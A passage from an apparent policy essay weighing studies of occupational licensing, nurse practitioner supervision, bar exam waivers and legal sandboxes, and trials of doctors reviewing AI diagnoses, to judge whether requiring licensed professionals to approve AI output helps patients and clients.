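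The employment estimate is less reliable. It dropped to 8 per cent, and was no longer statistically significant, when Kleiner and Soltas compared each occupation only with similar ones in the same state. Their measure of licensing is also rough. They looked up the law for 55 occupations, and where it required a licence, the share of workers reporting one was only about 7 percentage points higher than otherwise expected. The headline figures are therefore large extrapolations from fairly small differences in the share of workers reporting a licence. Kleiner and Soltas think their estimates are modestly inflated.

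### Who bears the loss

Kleiner and Soltas estimated the gains and losses from these effects using a model in which a licence is a compulsory period of training. Training may improve the work, but clients can't tell who has trained, which creates Akerlof's lemons problem.

The model estimates welfare from behaviour. If wages rise and people still leave the occupation, the extra pay evidently did not make up for the burden of qualifying. Total spending on the occupation shows whether clients think the better quality justifies the higher price. When clients can switch fairly easily to alternatives, spending falls if the price has risen by more than they value the improvement.

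With Kleiner and Soltas's central assumptions, the proportional change in the occupation's surplus is approximately

⅓ × (change in employment) + 0.6 × (change in total spending).

The surplus is what workers and consumers gain from trading in the occupation's services, compared with a world where nobody could enter it. The employment term measures the effect on workers, and the spending term measures the effect on consumers. The losses that Kleiner and Soltas report correspond to a fall in employment of about 24 per cent, somewhat below the headline figure, and a fall in spending of about 6 per cent. Workers lose about 8 per cent of the surplus and consumers about 3.5 per cent. Together they lose roughly 12 per cent, of which workers bear 70 per cent and consumers 30 per cent.

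The weights of ⅓ and 0.6 depend on how attached people are to their occupation and how readily clients switch, and Kleiner and Soltas took plausible values for both from earlier research. With other plausible values, the total loss ranges from 8 to 22 per cent and the workers' share from 37 to 85 per cent. The 70/30 split is therefore uncertain, though workers bear at least half of the loss under most of these combinations.

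Workers lose because qualifying costs them about 11 per cent of their lifetime income, and higher wages recover only a little under 60 per cent of that cost. People already in the trade often don't have to meet a new training requirement, so they get the higher wage without the cost of qualifying. Kleiner and Soltas point out that this is consistent with existing workers often supporting a licence that harms later entrants.

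Suppose a repair costs a homeowner $65 without licensing, and licensing raises the price by 15 per cent, or about $10. Kleiner and Soltas estimate that clients' willingness to pay rises by about 80 per cent as much as the price, so on average they value the added quality at $8 and are $2 worse off on each repair. A homeowner who would pay $15 more for a better repair gains $5, while one who would pay only $1 more loses $9 or goes without the repair.

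The estimated consumer loss is also too imprecise to distinguish from zero, and the data are compatible with consumers gaining up to about 4 per cent of the surplus. The evidence that licensing these occupations harms current and aspiring workers is much stronger than the evidence that it harms consumers.

The calculation leaves out harm to third parties and assumes that clients' willingness to pay reflects the true value of the training. Kleiner and Soltas acknowledge that their method could miss some of a licence's benefits if people undervalue training, for instance by hiring a handyman for a job that needs an electrician. Both limitations matter more in medicine, where careless antibiotic use can harm other people and most patients have little idea what an extra year of a doctor's training is worth to them.

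### Do clients get better work?

Willingness to pay is only an indirect sign of quality. *Consumer Protection in an Online World* (Farronato, Fradkin and colleagues, 2024) looked for more direct signs in individual transactions on a large online platform for home improvement. Customers choosing a professional responded more to reviews than to whether the platform had verified a licence, and a separate consumer survey gave similar results. In states with stricter licensing rules, customers had fewer competing professionals to choose from and paid higher prices, but neither demand nor customer satisfaction was higher.

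This could mean that customers learn little from the licence, or that they now get that information from reviews instead. Farronato and colleagues found some evidence that customers treat licences and reviews as substitutes, so a licence may matter more where there are no reviews.

A larger study reached a similar result with coarser data. Plemmons, Deyo and Rhine (2026), in *The Industry Costs and Benefits of Occupational Licensing*, linked licensing requirements for 38 occupations to 15 million American business establishments. Counties where licensing applied had fewer establishments per head. Consumer ratings were generally no higher and sometimes lower. The Institute for Humane Studies, a libertarian organisation at George Mason University, funded the work.

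Ratings are a reasonable test of whether a plumber turned up and fixed the tap, but not of faults that customers cannot see, such as wiring that may start a fire in ten years. Preventing hidden faults is the usual reason for licensing. These two studies are therefore stronger evidence against licensing painters than against licensing electricians, and they provide very little evidence about prescriptions.

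Some researchers have measured outcomes that do not depend on the customer's opinion. *Occupational Licensing and Maternal Health* (Anderson, Brown and colleagues, 2020) reviews several such studies. One compared the teeth of US Air Force recruits and found that those who grew up in states with the strictest rules for dentists had no better dental health, though basic dental services there cost more. Another found that state regulation of child care reduced the number of centres but raised the quality of care. The better care presumably helped only families that still had a centre nearby.

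### Midwives

Anderson and colleagues' study provides the best evidence that licensing can save lives. In the early twentieth century most American women gave birth at home with a single attendant, either a doctor or a midwife, who had sole responsibility for mother and child. A death could therefore be evidence about that attendant's work, whereas outcomes in a modern hospital depend on many licensed specialists. Midwifery had also been unregulated until states began to license it, so the researchers could measure the effect of introducing a licence. Most modern studies can measure only the effect of changing the terms of an existing one.

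Between 1900 and 1940, 22 states required midwives to hold a licence. Anderson and colleagues compared maternal deaths before and after each law with deaths over the same years in states that had not changed their rules. Licensing reduced maternal mortality by 7 to 8 per cent. The average was then 648 deaths per 100,000 live births, and the estimated reduction was about 44. Midwives attended roughly 40 per cent of births before the First World War. If the laws did not change that share, deaths among midwives' patients fell by about 18 per cent.

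Deaths from tetanus, and from blood infections unrelated to childbirth, did not fall when states passed midwifery laws. They should have fallen too if maternal deaths dropped because everyone was learning about germs, and the laws were part of the same movement. Maternal deaths had also not started to fall in the years just before a state passed its law. The laws' effect was strongest in towns and cities, where by many accounts officials enforced them more strictly.

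In eight of the 18 states with figures from before and after the law, a midwife could qualify by taking basic instruction from a public health nurse or county health officer. Even these modest requirements were associated with a fall of about 5 per cent. Requiring an exam had no detectable further effect. Requiring a diploma from a midwifery school seemed to help more, but the difference could be due to chance. This is the result one would hope for under Leland's theory of minimum standards, since a low standard achieved much of the benefit at little cost.

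Much of the instruction concerned what midwives should not do. Several states banned them from using forceps or giving drugs, and New Jersey and Washington required them to call a doctor if labour became abnormal. Deaths from childbed fever, an infection attendants often carried on their hands, fell by about 8 per cent. Deaths from other causes fell by about 7 per cent, which suggests that midwives also got better at recognising when to send for help.

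Doctors had led the campaign against midwives, and some wanted to abolish the occupation. They blamed midwives for childbed fever, although studies from the period found that more mothers died when a doctor attended than when a trained midwife did. The case for these laws therefore came partly from competitors making a doubtful argument, but the laws still seem to have saved lives.

### Doctors and lawyers

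Every state licenses doctors and lawyers, so estimates based on differences between states do not measure the effect of licensing these professions compared with leaving them unlicensed. Kleiner and Soltas left such occupations out of their main sample and call their main findings "uninformative" about those occupations. The loss of 12 per cent is an average for occupations that some states license and others do not, so it is not an estimate of the cost of licensing medicine or law.

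They do offer a guess about doctors and lawyers, based on the finding that clients seem to value a licence more in occupations that most states license. If that trend continues, licensing adds nothing to willingness to pay in occupations that no state licenses and about 50 per cent in those that every state does, which would be enough to make licensing doctors and lawyers worthwhile. The guess is plausible and fits the historical finding that states tended to license riskier occupations first. But it extrapolates beyond the data, and individual occupations vary widely around the trend. It also still assumes that clients know what good work is worth.

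There is a little direct historical evidence on doctors. Illinois began requiring a licence to practise medicine in 1877, and within a year its board of health estimated that the law had forced at least 1,400 practitioners without a medical degree out of the state. That shows the law reduced supply, but not whether patients were better off. Anderson and colleagues also describe a finding by the economists Law and Kim that stricter physician licensing was associated with fewer deaths from appendicitis and childbirth in the early twentieth century. The childbirth figures came only from 1920 and 1930, and the appendicitis figures from three years, so other changes in those decades could explain the pattern.

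The cost of restricting entry to medicine is easier to see in the number of doctors. The blog Conversable Economist quotes figures from the economists Joshua Gottlieb and Sean Nicholson. The United States has 2.7 practising physicians per 1,000 people, against an OECD average of 3.8. Between 1980 and 2025 its population grew by 50 per cent, while first-year places at traditional medical schools grew by 34 per cent. In 2025 there were 2.3 applicants for each place. Other rich countries license doctors too, so the shortfall probably has more to do with how many people the United States trains and admits than with licensing itself.

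States differ in how much they let nurse practitioners do without a doctor, and in how hard their bar exams are. Researchers can use those differences to measure the effect of changing a licence's terms, but not the effect of requiring a licence at all.

### What carries over to a rule about AI

Requiring a doctor to approve an AI system's output also changes an existing regime, and it distributes costs differently from an ordinary licence. In Kleiner and Soltas's model, workers bear most of the loss because they pay for the training. A review requirement adds no training and creates paid work for doctors who are already licensed, so the cost probably falls mainly on patients and on the companies selling the software. The model's 70/30 split therefore does not apply, and existing professionals may well gain.

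The comparison between the price and the value of the added quality still applies. Suppose review adds $10 to the cost of renewing a prescription. With the invented error rates used earlier, a doctor who makes no false corrections prevents one wrong renewal in every 100, so review is worth $10 if a wrong renewal does at least $1,000 of harm on average. If the doctor also changes 1 per cent of the correct answers to wrong ones, review prevents a net one wrong renewal in every 5,000, and the average harm would have to be at least $50,000. A missed interaction between two drugs might do that much harm, but a 90-day supply that should have been for 30 days usually would not.

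Patients' choices probably won't show which case applies. Someone who pays extra for a doctor to review her renewal doesn't see how many errors the doctor catches, so her choice mostly reflects how much she trusts doctors. Star ratings for a medical chatbot would have the same weakness.

The midwifery laws show that regulation can do a lot of good when existing practice is dangerous and the remedy is simple, like handwashing. How far that applies to AI depends on how often the software goes wrong without a rule and what patients would use instead. The laws also differ somewhat from a requirement that a doctor approve the software's work. They set standards for midwives and rules for when to call a doctor, but a licensed midwife still attended normal births on her own. The closest equivalent for prescription renewals is a standard that the software itself must meet, with a duty to refer unusual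 cases. That is more like what Utah plans for Doctronic after the first 250 reviews than like having a doctor approve every refill.

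## What happened when people with lesser credentials were allowed to do the work?

Some American states require a doctor to formally oversee nurse practitioners, who are registered nurses with graduate training that qualifies them to diagnose patients and prescribe drugs. Other states have dropped the requirement. A few have let people practise law without a bar exam or without a law degree. These are the closest human precedents for letting AI work with less supervision, but they are imperfect because a nurse practitioner has trained for years, can examine patients in person, and can lose her licence.

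### What a collaboration agreement buys

In the strictest states, a nurse practitioner must sign a contract with a doctor, usually called a collaborative practice agreement, before she can practise. The contract can limit where she works, what she does and which drugs she prescribes, and can require the doctor to consult with her or review her records (Styrsky, Matias and Cavanaugh, *Restrictions to Care*, 2025). The paper's publisher, the Pacific Legal Foundation, represents nurses suing over such rules in Nebraska and California. By the paper's count, roughly a third of states require an agreement throughout the nurse's career, at least for prescribing. Another third require one only for an initial period, which in Arkansas is 6,240 hours, or about three years of full-time work. The rest require none.

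These agreements resemble sampled review more than case-by-case review. The nurse sees the patient and decides on treatment, and if the doctor reads the chart at all, it is usually after the patient has gone home.

The best figures on what nurses pay doctors for collaborative practice agreements come from a 2017 survey by the national council of state nursing boards, analysed in *The Economic Burden and Practice Restrictions Associated With Collaborative Practice Agreements* (Martin and Alexander, 2019). The survey covered 8,701 advanced practice nurses, most of them nurse practitioners, in 29 states. One in five said they or their employer paid a doctor for the agreement, but only about 4 per cent paid a regular fee out of their own pockets. The median fee for nurses who paid it themselves was $650 to set up the agreement and $500 a month to keep it going. A few paid much more, up to $50,000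 to set it up or $4,167 a month.

Fees were most common among nurses who worked without a doctor nearby. In private practices run by nurses, 54 per cent of nurses reported a fee, compared with 10 per cent in practices run by doctors. Rural nurses reported fees more often than urban ones.

Most clinics could afford a fee of $500 a month, which adds $2 to each visit if a nurse sees 3,000 patients a year. Finding and keeping a doctor may be the bigger problem. Styrsky and colleagues cite a 2020 survey in which more than a third of mental health nurses had experienced a disruption to their agreement with a doctor, which can happen when the doctor retires or moves away.

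Some companies now match nurses with supervising doctors for a fee. Vitaglione (2025), reporting from North Carolina, found them advertising supervision to doctors as a "side hustle" that takes little time. Single Aim's *How Many NPs Can a Physician Supervise?*, a guide from a vendor in this market, gives an average fee of about $464 a month in five states with no limit on how many nurses one doctor may supervise, and about $636 in five states with a limit. The higher fee seems to reflect a scarcity of doctors available to sign, although a doctor with fewer nurses may also give each of them more time.

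The amount of review by supervising doctors varies a lot. About 57 per cent of the nurses in Martin and Alexander's survey said their supervising doctor reviewed medical records, and half spoke with the doctor in person at least once a month. In a more recent survey of 1,486 nurse practitioners in North Carolina, reported in the urgent-care journal JUCM, 35 per cent said their supervisor had never been at the same site in the previous six months. Doctors can read charts from anywhere, so those supervisors may still have reviewed the nurses' work. Both surveys also rely on nurses' own accounts, and many nurses want the supervision requirement removed.

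In Martin and Alexander's survey, 94 per cent of the nurses had discussed at least one case with a doctor on their team in the past month, and 79 per cent had referred one. It was less common for a doctor to check the records. Much of the help that patients got from doctors probably came because the nurse recognised that she needed a doctor's help.

### What happened when states dropped the requirement

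Kleiner, Marier and colleagues (2016), in *Relaxing Occupational Licensing Requirements*, used insurance claims and found that stricter rules on nurse practitioners raised the price of a well-child visit, a routine check-up for a healthy child, by 3 to 16 per cent. Where nurse practitioners had more independence, they earned more and doctors earned less, which suggests the two compete for some of the same work.

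They found no sign that the rules affected quality or safety. The outcomes they checked included infant mortality and malpractice premiums, according to an earlier version of the paper (Kleiner, Marier and colleagues, 2014). Neither measure is likely to detect a small change in the quality of check-ups. Most infant deaths, for example, result from causes such as premature birth and birth defects, which a slightly better or worse check-up would not change. The finding is therefore good evidence against a disastrous decline in care, but weak evidence against a modest one.

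Between 1990 and 2014, states let nurse practitioners prescribe without a doctor's oversight at different times. Alexander and Schnell (2019), in *Just what the nurse practitioner ordered*, used those differences in timing to estimate the effect on mental health. After the change, people reported better mental health, and deaths related to mental illness fell. In the working-paper version, these deaths include suicides.

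The improvements were concentrated in areas with few doctors and among people who had trouble seeing one, as one would expect if the benefit came from treating more people. If nurses had instead prescribed better without a supervisor, patients in well-served areas should have gained too. States chose when to change their laws, and a state worried about mental health may have taken other measures at the same time, but those measures could explain this pattern only if they helped the same underserved groups.

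The source of the extra care is less clear. Markowitz and Adams found that these rules have little effect on most of nurses' decisions about work, though nurses work longer hours and are more often self-employed where they need no oversight from a doctor. Some of the increase in one state may also come from nurses leaving another. Styrsky and colleagues cite a study of North Carolina after neighbouring Virginia opened a path to independence in 2018. It found that many of North Carolina's nurse practitioners took jobs in Virginia, and that the number per head in North Carolina's interior counties fell by 20 per cent. Comparing the two states would therefore exaggerate how much independence adds to the total supply of care.

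Nurse practitioners don't always work where legislators hoped they would. Florida's 2020 law lets experienced nurse practitioners work unsupervised only in primary care, but the American Medical Association, the main doctors' lobby, describes research in *With expanded scope, where do NPs practice?* (2026) that found they gave primary care "short shrift". Employers can also keep restrictions that the law has dropped. *Enhancing Psychiatric Mental Health Nurse Practitioner Practice*, which draws on interviews with 94 regulators, clinicians and managers, found institutions that limited psychiatric nurses more than the law required.

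### Nurse practitioners in place of doctors

The most careful evidence on the other side comes from *The Productivity of Professions* (Chan and Chen, 2022). In December 2016 the Veterans Health Administration, which runs hospitals for American veterans, allowed its nurse practitioners to work without a doctor's supervision, regardless of state law. Chan and Chen studied 1.1 million daytime visits to 44 of the agency's emergency departments over the next three years.

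The departments were sending nurses younger and healthier patients than doctors, which biases a simple comparison in the nurses' favour. Nurses' patients stayed 120 minutes on average, against 175 for doctors' patients. In the next 30 days, 0.8 per cent of nurses' patients had a preventable hospitalisation (one that good earlier care should have avoided), against 1.4 per cent of doctors' patients.

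Chan and Chen got around this by using the staff rota. Departments set their schedules months ahead, so veterans who arrive on a Tuesday with two nurse practitioners on duty should be much like those who arrive on a Tuesday with none. The main difference is that the first group is more likely to see a nurse practitioner. Patients' ages, illnesses and vital signs were indeed similar however many nurse practitioners were on duty.

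Compared this way, nurse practitioners kept patients 11 per cent longer and their care cost 7 per cent more. They also raised preventable hospitalisations by 20 per cent of the average rate, or about one more for every 400 patients. Deaths within 30 days showed no statistically significant difference, but the uncertainty is wide: the data are compatible with anything from fewer deaths to one extra death for every 900 patients.

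The nurses ordered more scans and consulted specialists more often. They prescribed fewer opioids and more antibiotics. Chan and Chen interpret this as caution by less skilled clinicians, because it is usually worse to prescribe an unnecessary opioid than to withhold a needed one, while the opposite is true of antibiotics. Even so, the nurses' patients came back with infections more often. Some of the gaps were smaller for nurses with more experience, and the gaps in cost and length of stay were smaller for simpler cases.

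Nurse practitioners earn about half as much as doctors, but the savings on pay did not cover the cost of the extra care. Chan and Chen estimate that assigning a quarter of emergency patients to nurse practitioners costs the Veterans Health Administration a net $129 million a year. If nurse practitioners treated only the least complex quarter of cases, the net cost would be about one-fifth of that for cases of average complexity.

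The two professions also overlap a great deal in performance. When a nurse practitioner and a doctor are picked at random, the nurse practitioner performs better up to 38 per cent of the time. Within either profession, a clinician at the 25th percentile of performance generates about $900,000 a year more in medical spending than one at the 75th, which is about three times the average gap between the professions. Yet the departments did not pay their better doctors noticeably more or give them harder cases. They assigned patients mainly by the clinician's title, which does predict quality, but fairly poorly.

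Copies of the same AI software behave much more alike than two doctors or two lawyers do, so a regulator can learn a lot about all of them by testing one copy well. But the copies also share mistakes, so software that misjudges a certain kind of chest pain harms patients in every clinic that uses it, not just the patients of one nurse.

### Removing a supervisor is not replacing a doctor

Chan and Chen studied what happens when a nurse treats a patient whom a doctor would otherwise have treated, while Alexander and Schnell studied what happens to a whole state's population when nurses no longer need a doctor's oversight to prescribe. Because the two studies measure different changes, their results don't necessarily contradict each other, though they seem to.

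The difference is easier to see in symbols. Let *D* be how well patients do with a doctor, *S* with a supervised nurse practitioner, *N* with an unsupervised one, and *U* with no care at all. When a state drops the requirement, a share *a* of patients keep the same nurse without her supervisor. A share *b* get care they would have gone without, and a share *d* see a nurse instead of a doctor. The average change is then

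*a*(*N* − *S*) + *b*(*N* − *U*) − *d*(*D* − *N*).

Chan and Chen estimated only *D* − *N*, and only in emergency departments, where every patient would have seen someone. Studies of state laws estimate the whole sum.

Suppose, with invented scores, that patients' outcomes score 8 with a doctor, 7 with a nurse practitioner, supervised or not, and 2 with no care. After a state stops requiring supervision, 300 people in a county of 1,000 keep their nurse, 50 get care for the first time and 100 switch from a doctor to a nurse. The total gain is 50 × 5 − 100 × 1, or 150 points, even though doctors are better. If 300 people switch instead of 100, the county loses 50 points. The same law can therefore help a place where doctors are scarce and harm one where they are plentiful. This may be one reason studies of these laws disagree. Chan and Chen describe the literature as mixed, with some researchers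 finding better access and others very little change.

None of these studies isolates *N* − *S*, the effect of supervision on patients who keep the same nurse. Chan and Chen mention a study by Currie and Zhang of primary care at the Veterans Health Administration, which found that nurse practitioners and physician assistants may do no worse than doctors. Most of those clinicians worked under a doctor's supervision, because the data mostly predate the change of December 2016. The unsupervised nurses in Chan and Chen's study did not match doctors, but supervision may not explain the difference between the two studies. Primary care is simpler than emergency care, and the gaps Chan and Chen found in cost and length of stay shrank in simpler cases. They also found that nurses' patients did no better when the doctors on duty that day were more skilled.

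AI could change the balance between people who gain care and people who get worse care more than nurse practitioners did. A nurse freed from supervision might work a few more hours or open a clinic. Software can take on almost any number of patients, so it could reach many more people who now get no care, but it could also replace doctors in many more cases where the doctors do better.

### Lawyers who skipped the bar exam

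Law offers fewer precedents because it never divided its work among occupations as medicine did. Between 1880 and 1990, the number of medical occupations listed in the US census rose from four to 25, while the number of legal occupations rose from one (lawyers) to two (lawyers and judges), according to Taylor Poppe's count in *Law Jobs* (2025). So the best studies are of law graduates who differ only in whether they passed the bar exam.

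Many states used to admit graduates of certain law schools without an exam, under a rule called the diploma privilege. Four states abolished it in the 1980s. Rozema (2021), in *Does the Bar Exam Protect the Public?*, compared graduates of the affected law schools before and after the change with lawyers in nearby states whose rules had not changed. For the first ten years of their careers, lawyers admitted without the exam received public sanctions at about the same rate as lawyers who had passed it. After that, their sanction rate gradually became higher. According to the paper's conclusion, as reproduced by TaxProf Blog (2021), the exam requirement reduced the share of lawyers sanctioned within 25 years from 5.1 to 3.9 per cent.

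That is 12 fewer sanctioned lawyers per thousand over 25 years. The exam may not explain the whole difference. Rozema points out that the four states changed other rules at about the same time, for example by adding a separate ethics exam or barring applicants with felony convictions. It would also be odd if an exam on legal knowledge had no visible effect on new lawyers but improved the conduct of lawyers in their fifties.

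Wisconsin still grants the diploma privilege to graduates of its two law schools. Markovic (2022), in *Protecting the Guild or Protecting the Public?*, found that these graduates make up 62.9 per cent of the state's active lawyers and accounted for 62.0 per cent of its 666 public disciplinary decisions between 2005 and 2019. Rozema's figures imply a higher discipline rate for these graduates, which would have put their share of decisions at about 69 per cent. The average disciplined lawyer in Wisconsin had been practising for more than 23 years, long enough for the gap Rozema found to appear.

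Markovic also compared Wisconsin with other states. Wisconsin had 7.4 complaints a year per 100 lawyers, compared with an average of 7.3. Its regulators charged 0.16 lawyers per 100 with misconduct, about half the average. The comparison is rough, since states differ in how easily clients can complain and how readily regulators bring charges.

However, discipline is a poor measure of competence. Only 12.9 per cent of Wisconsin's disciplinary decisions involved competence, and most of those involved other violations too. Complaints, like customer ratings, miss harm that clients cannot see, and Markovic notes that many clients do not know when their lawyer has done something wrong. A tenant who loses her flat after her lawyer overlooks a good defence may well think she never had a case. The studies therefore show that the bar exam does little to prevent misconduct that clients notice and regulators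 punish, but they are much weaker evidence about the quality of legal advice.

Wisconsin's graduates have also spent three years at law school, so the state removed the bar exam as a second check but kept the training. An AI system that passes the bar exam is in nearly the opposite position, since it has passed the exam without the education the exam was meant to confirm.

### Technicians, paraprofessionals and new kinds of firm

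Washington was the first state to license people without law degrees to give legal advice on their own. Its Supreme Court created the role of limited licence legal technician in 2012, and the first technicians began work in 2015. They could advise clients on divorce, custody and other family matters, and prepare documents for them. To qualify, they took college and law school courses, passed exams and worked for 3,000 hours under a lawyer.

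In June 2020 the court voted to stop admitting new technicians, citing the cost of running the programme and the small number of people interested in it. Those already licensed could continue. Washington had fewer than 50 technicians at the time, and the court did not say that they had harmed clients. Technicians had to train for years to do a narrow range of work, and the court declined to widen it to subjects such as eviction and debt. The programme's failure therefore suggests that a limited licence can require too much training for the work it allows. It is weaker evidence that people without law degrees give bad advice.

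Arizona went further in 2021, when it began licensing legal paraprofessionals to advise clients and appear in court without a lawyer's supervision. They may handle family cases, smaller civil cases, administrative matters and criminal cases that carry no risk of jail. The same reform let nonlawyers own law firms, and by April 2025 the state had licensed 136 firms under the new rule, including an arm of the accounting company KPMG.

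We can learn little about lesser credentials from the firms, because the change concerns who owns them. Lawyers still do the legal work, and each firm must have a lawyer responsible for compliance. Many of the firms handle personal injury claims, for which clients could already find a lawyer who would charge nothing unless the client won. The paraprofessionals are the better precedent, but there are far fewer of them than lawyers and they have been working for only a few years.

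Since 2020, Utah's Supreme Court has let companies and charities apply to a regulatory sandbox, where they can offer legal services that the rules would otherwise forbid, including services provided by non-lawyers or software. In *The World Needs More Lawyers*, a paper for the Federalist Society's Regulatory Transparency Project, Weissmann, Greenberg and colleagues (2023) give the example of Holy Cross Ministries, a charity that set out to train two bilingual community health workers to advise people on medical debt. They report that non-lawyers helped more than 2,500 clients in the first nine months. Utah tightened its entry criteria in 2024, and by April 2025 11 providers remained, down from 39 in 2022.

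The office that runs the sandbox collects complaints about three kinds of harm: a wrong legal result, a legal right that the client failed to use, and a service that the client didn't need. It has reported well under one such complaint per thousand services. Ordinary lawyers also have a low complaint rate. If a lawyer handles 50 matters a year, Markovic's average of 7.3 complaints per 100 lawyers comes to about one complaint per 700 matters. The two rates are not really comparable, because a "service" in the sandbox can be as small as one completed form, and a complaint to a lawyers' regulator can be about rudeness.

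Arizona's complaint figures must also be interpreted carefully. Between 2015 and 2017, its lawyers drew 17.8 complaints per 100 lawyers a year, the highest rate of any state in Markovic's comparison and more than twice the average. Someone who compared Arizona's paraprofessionals with lawyers in other states could easily blame the reform for a difference that existed before it.

Low complaint rates rule out some fears, such as a wave of obvious fraud. But clients of these services often had no lawyer before and know little about what a lawyer would have done for them, so they are probably even less likely than other clients to notice a mistake. A better test would be for experienced lawyers to read a random sample of files, some prepared by lawyers and some by others, without knowing who had done the work.

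### Supervision on paper and review in practice

In many cases, the supervision requirement that states lifted for nurse practitioners had amounted to a contract and a monthly payment. If more than 40 per cent of supervised nurse practitioners have no doctor reviewing their records, a study that compares states with and without the requirement mostly measures the effect of the contract. It is then unsurprising that lifting the requirement did no visible harm to quality. This is a good argument against requiring signatures, but it does not show that careful review would be useless, because these laws seldom ensured it took place.

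The legal studies have a similar limit. The bar exam tests a lawyer once, before she has any clients, and nobody has to check her contracts or advice afterward. Finding that the exam makes little difference to discipline doesn't show what would happen if another lawyer regularly checked her work.

The medical news site MDedge described a doctor living in Massachusetts who agreed to supervise a nurse. According to court records, the doctor only skimmed the agreement and did not look into what her duties were. But she said she was available for two years to answer the nurse's questions. She may have neglected her formal role and still been of some use to patients, if the nurse knew when to call.

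The comparison with AI is weakest here. A nurse practitioner who is unsure can ask a colleague, and she has good reasons to, because she sees the patient's face and could lose her licence. Software refers a case to a doctor only if its developers have built it to recognise the cases it is likely to get wrong. Utah's AI prescribing pilots depend heavily on that ability, and having a doctor sign the remaining cases does not give it to the software.

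Researchers could measure the value of real review without a new law, because some supervising doctors already read their nurses' charts every week and others never do. They could compare how similar patients fare under each kind of doctor, ideally after assigning nurses to the doctors at random. This would give a direct estimate of *N* − *S* and be a better guide to supervising AI than any comparison between states that require a signature and states that do not.

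## Do doctors and lawyers catch the AI's mistakes?

Trials of doctors working with AI give a rough idea of how many of its errors careful reviewers catch. For lawyers, the main evidence is a growing list of AI errors that reached a court. Both kinds of evidence are easier to interpret if we first know how good a reviewer has to be for review to help at all.

### How good does a reviewer have to be?

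The share of wrong answers left after review, from the formula given earlier, is *e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*f*, where *e* is the AI's error rate, *c* the catch rate and *f* the rate of false corrections. Suppose a doctor catches 40 per cent of the AI's errors and wrongly changes 1 per cent of its correct answers. If the AI is wrong in 5 per cent of cases, review cuts the error rate to 3.95 per cent. If the AI is wrong in 1 per cent of cases, review by the same doctor raises the error rate to 1.59 per cent, because there are now 99 correct answers for every wrong one.

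Review breaks even when the errors caught equal the correct answers spoiled, or *ec* = (1 − *e*)*f*. Solving for the error rate gives

*e* = *f*/(*c* + *f*),

which is about 2.4 per cent for this doctor. A review rule can therefore help patients while the software is mediocre and harm them once it improves, even if the doctors are as careful as before.

This calculation treats all errors as equally harmful. If a missed error does ten times as much harm as a false correction, the break-even point falls to about 0.25 per cent. That ratio may be realistic for the woman renewing her blood-pressure tablets. A missed drug interaction could put her in hospital, while a wrongly refused renewal might only mean she has to make a phone call, though the harm could be greater if she ran out of tablets before it was resolved.

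The formula also assumes that a doctor who spots an error replaces it with the right answer, and that *c* and *f* stay the same as the AI improves. The second assumption is doubtful because better software makes fewer obvious mistakes, so the ones that remain are probably harder to spot. People are also more likely to miss things that are rare. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, participants looked for tools in cluttered images resembling X-rayed luggage. They missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30 per cent when only one image in a hundred did. Doctors who come to trust good software may also make fewer false corrections, and it is hard to say in advance whether that would outweigh the extra missed errors.

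### What doctors do when the AI is wrong

*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that found evidence of automation bias. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms using suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20 per cent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82 and 46 per cent.

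Real screening software is wrong much less often than that, and no patient's health was at stake, so these numbers probably don't apply in a clinic. But the gap between the two groups matters for licensing, because a radiologist in her first year of practice holds the same licence as one in her twentieth. A law that requires only a licensed reviewer treats them as equally good at checking.

AI can also mislead by failing to flag something. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 mammograms with and without AI prompts. For cancers the AI missed, the readers' median detection rate was 71 per cent without the prompts and 39 per cent with them. The study was small, and the researchers deliberately included many AI errors.

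Training doctors about AI does not remove the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues, 2025) tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted serious errors in three of the six suggestions. These doctors scored 73 per cent on diagnostic reasoning, against 85 per cent for those offered unaltered suggestions, a difference of 14 points after adjustment. If the planted errors did no damage on the other three cases, the drop on the faulty ones was about 28 points. About 70 per cent of participants chose to look at the suggestions, according to NEJM Clinician. All of the doctors had taken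 the course, so the trial can't show whether untrained doctors would have done worse.

Some of this may be ordinary deference to advice. Sánchez cites an experiment that gave doctors the same wrong advice, attributed to either an AI system or a human expert, and their accuracy fell by a similar amount in both cases. A doctor who signs off on a colleague's recommendation may therefore be similarly prone to missing mistakes.

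*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) gives enough detail to calculate both a catch rate and a rate of false corrections. Forty-six doctors working in dermatology answered multiple-choice questions about skin disease. They then saw an AI system's answers and the sources it cited, and could change their own answers. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

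Doctors clearly did better with the AI than alone, but judging a licensed intermediary requirement means comparing AI that a doctor has reviewed with AI alone. The paper's counts imply that the AI was wrong in 92 of the 736 decisions. The doctors ended up with the right answer in 31 of those (34 per cent). In the 644 decisions where the AI was right, they ended up with a wrong answer in 67 (about 10 per cent). In 61 of those 67, the doctor had started with a wrong answer and kept it. Overall, the AI alone was wrong in 12.5 per cent of decisions, and doctors with the final say were wrong in 17.4 per cent. At these rates, review would reduce errors only if the AI were wrong more than about 24 per cent of the time.

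This trial used Llama 4 Scout, which is far from the best model available. Chanda and colleagues found that GPT-5 correctly answered about 93 per cent of a larger set of the same kind of questions. If doctors had treated those answers as they treated Llama 4 Scout's, they would have roughly doubled GPT-5's error rate.

Citations, which people often suggest as a safeguard, had mixed effects. When doctors had the wrong answer and the AI had the right one, they switched in 77 per cent of cases if they thought a cited source supported the AI, and in 34 per cent if they did not. But when doctors were right and the AI was wrong, they kept their correct answer in only 8 of 23 cases if a source seemed to support the AI, compared with 23 of 25 if none did. That difference is very large, but it comes from only 48 cases.

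### What doctors do when the AI is right

In Chanda and colleagues' trial, doctors lost more accuracy by rejecting the AI's correct answers than they gained by catching its wrong ones. Other trials also suggest that doctors often fail to use good advice.

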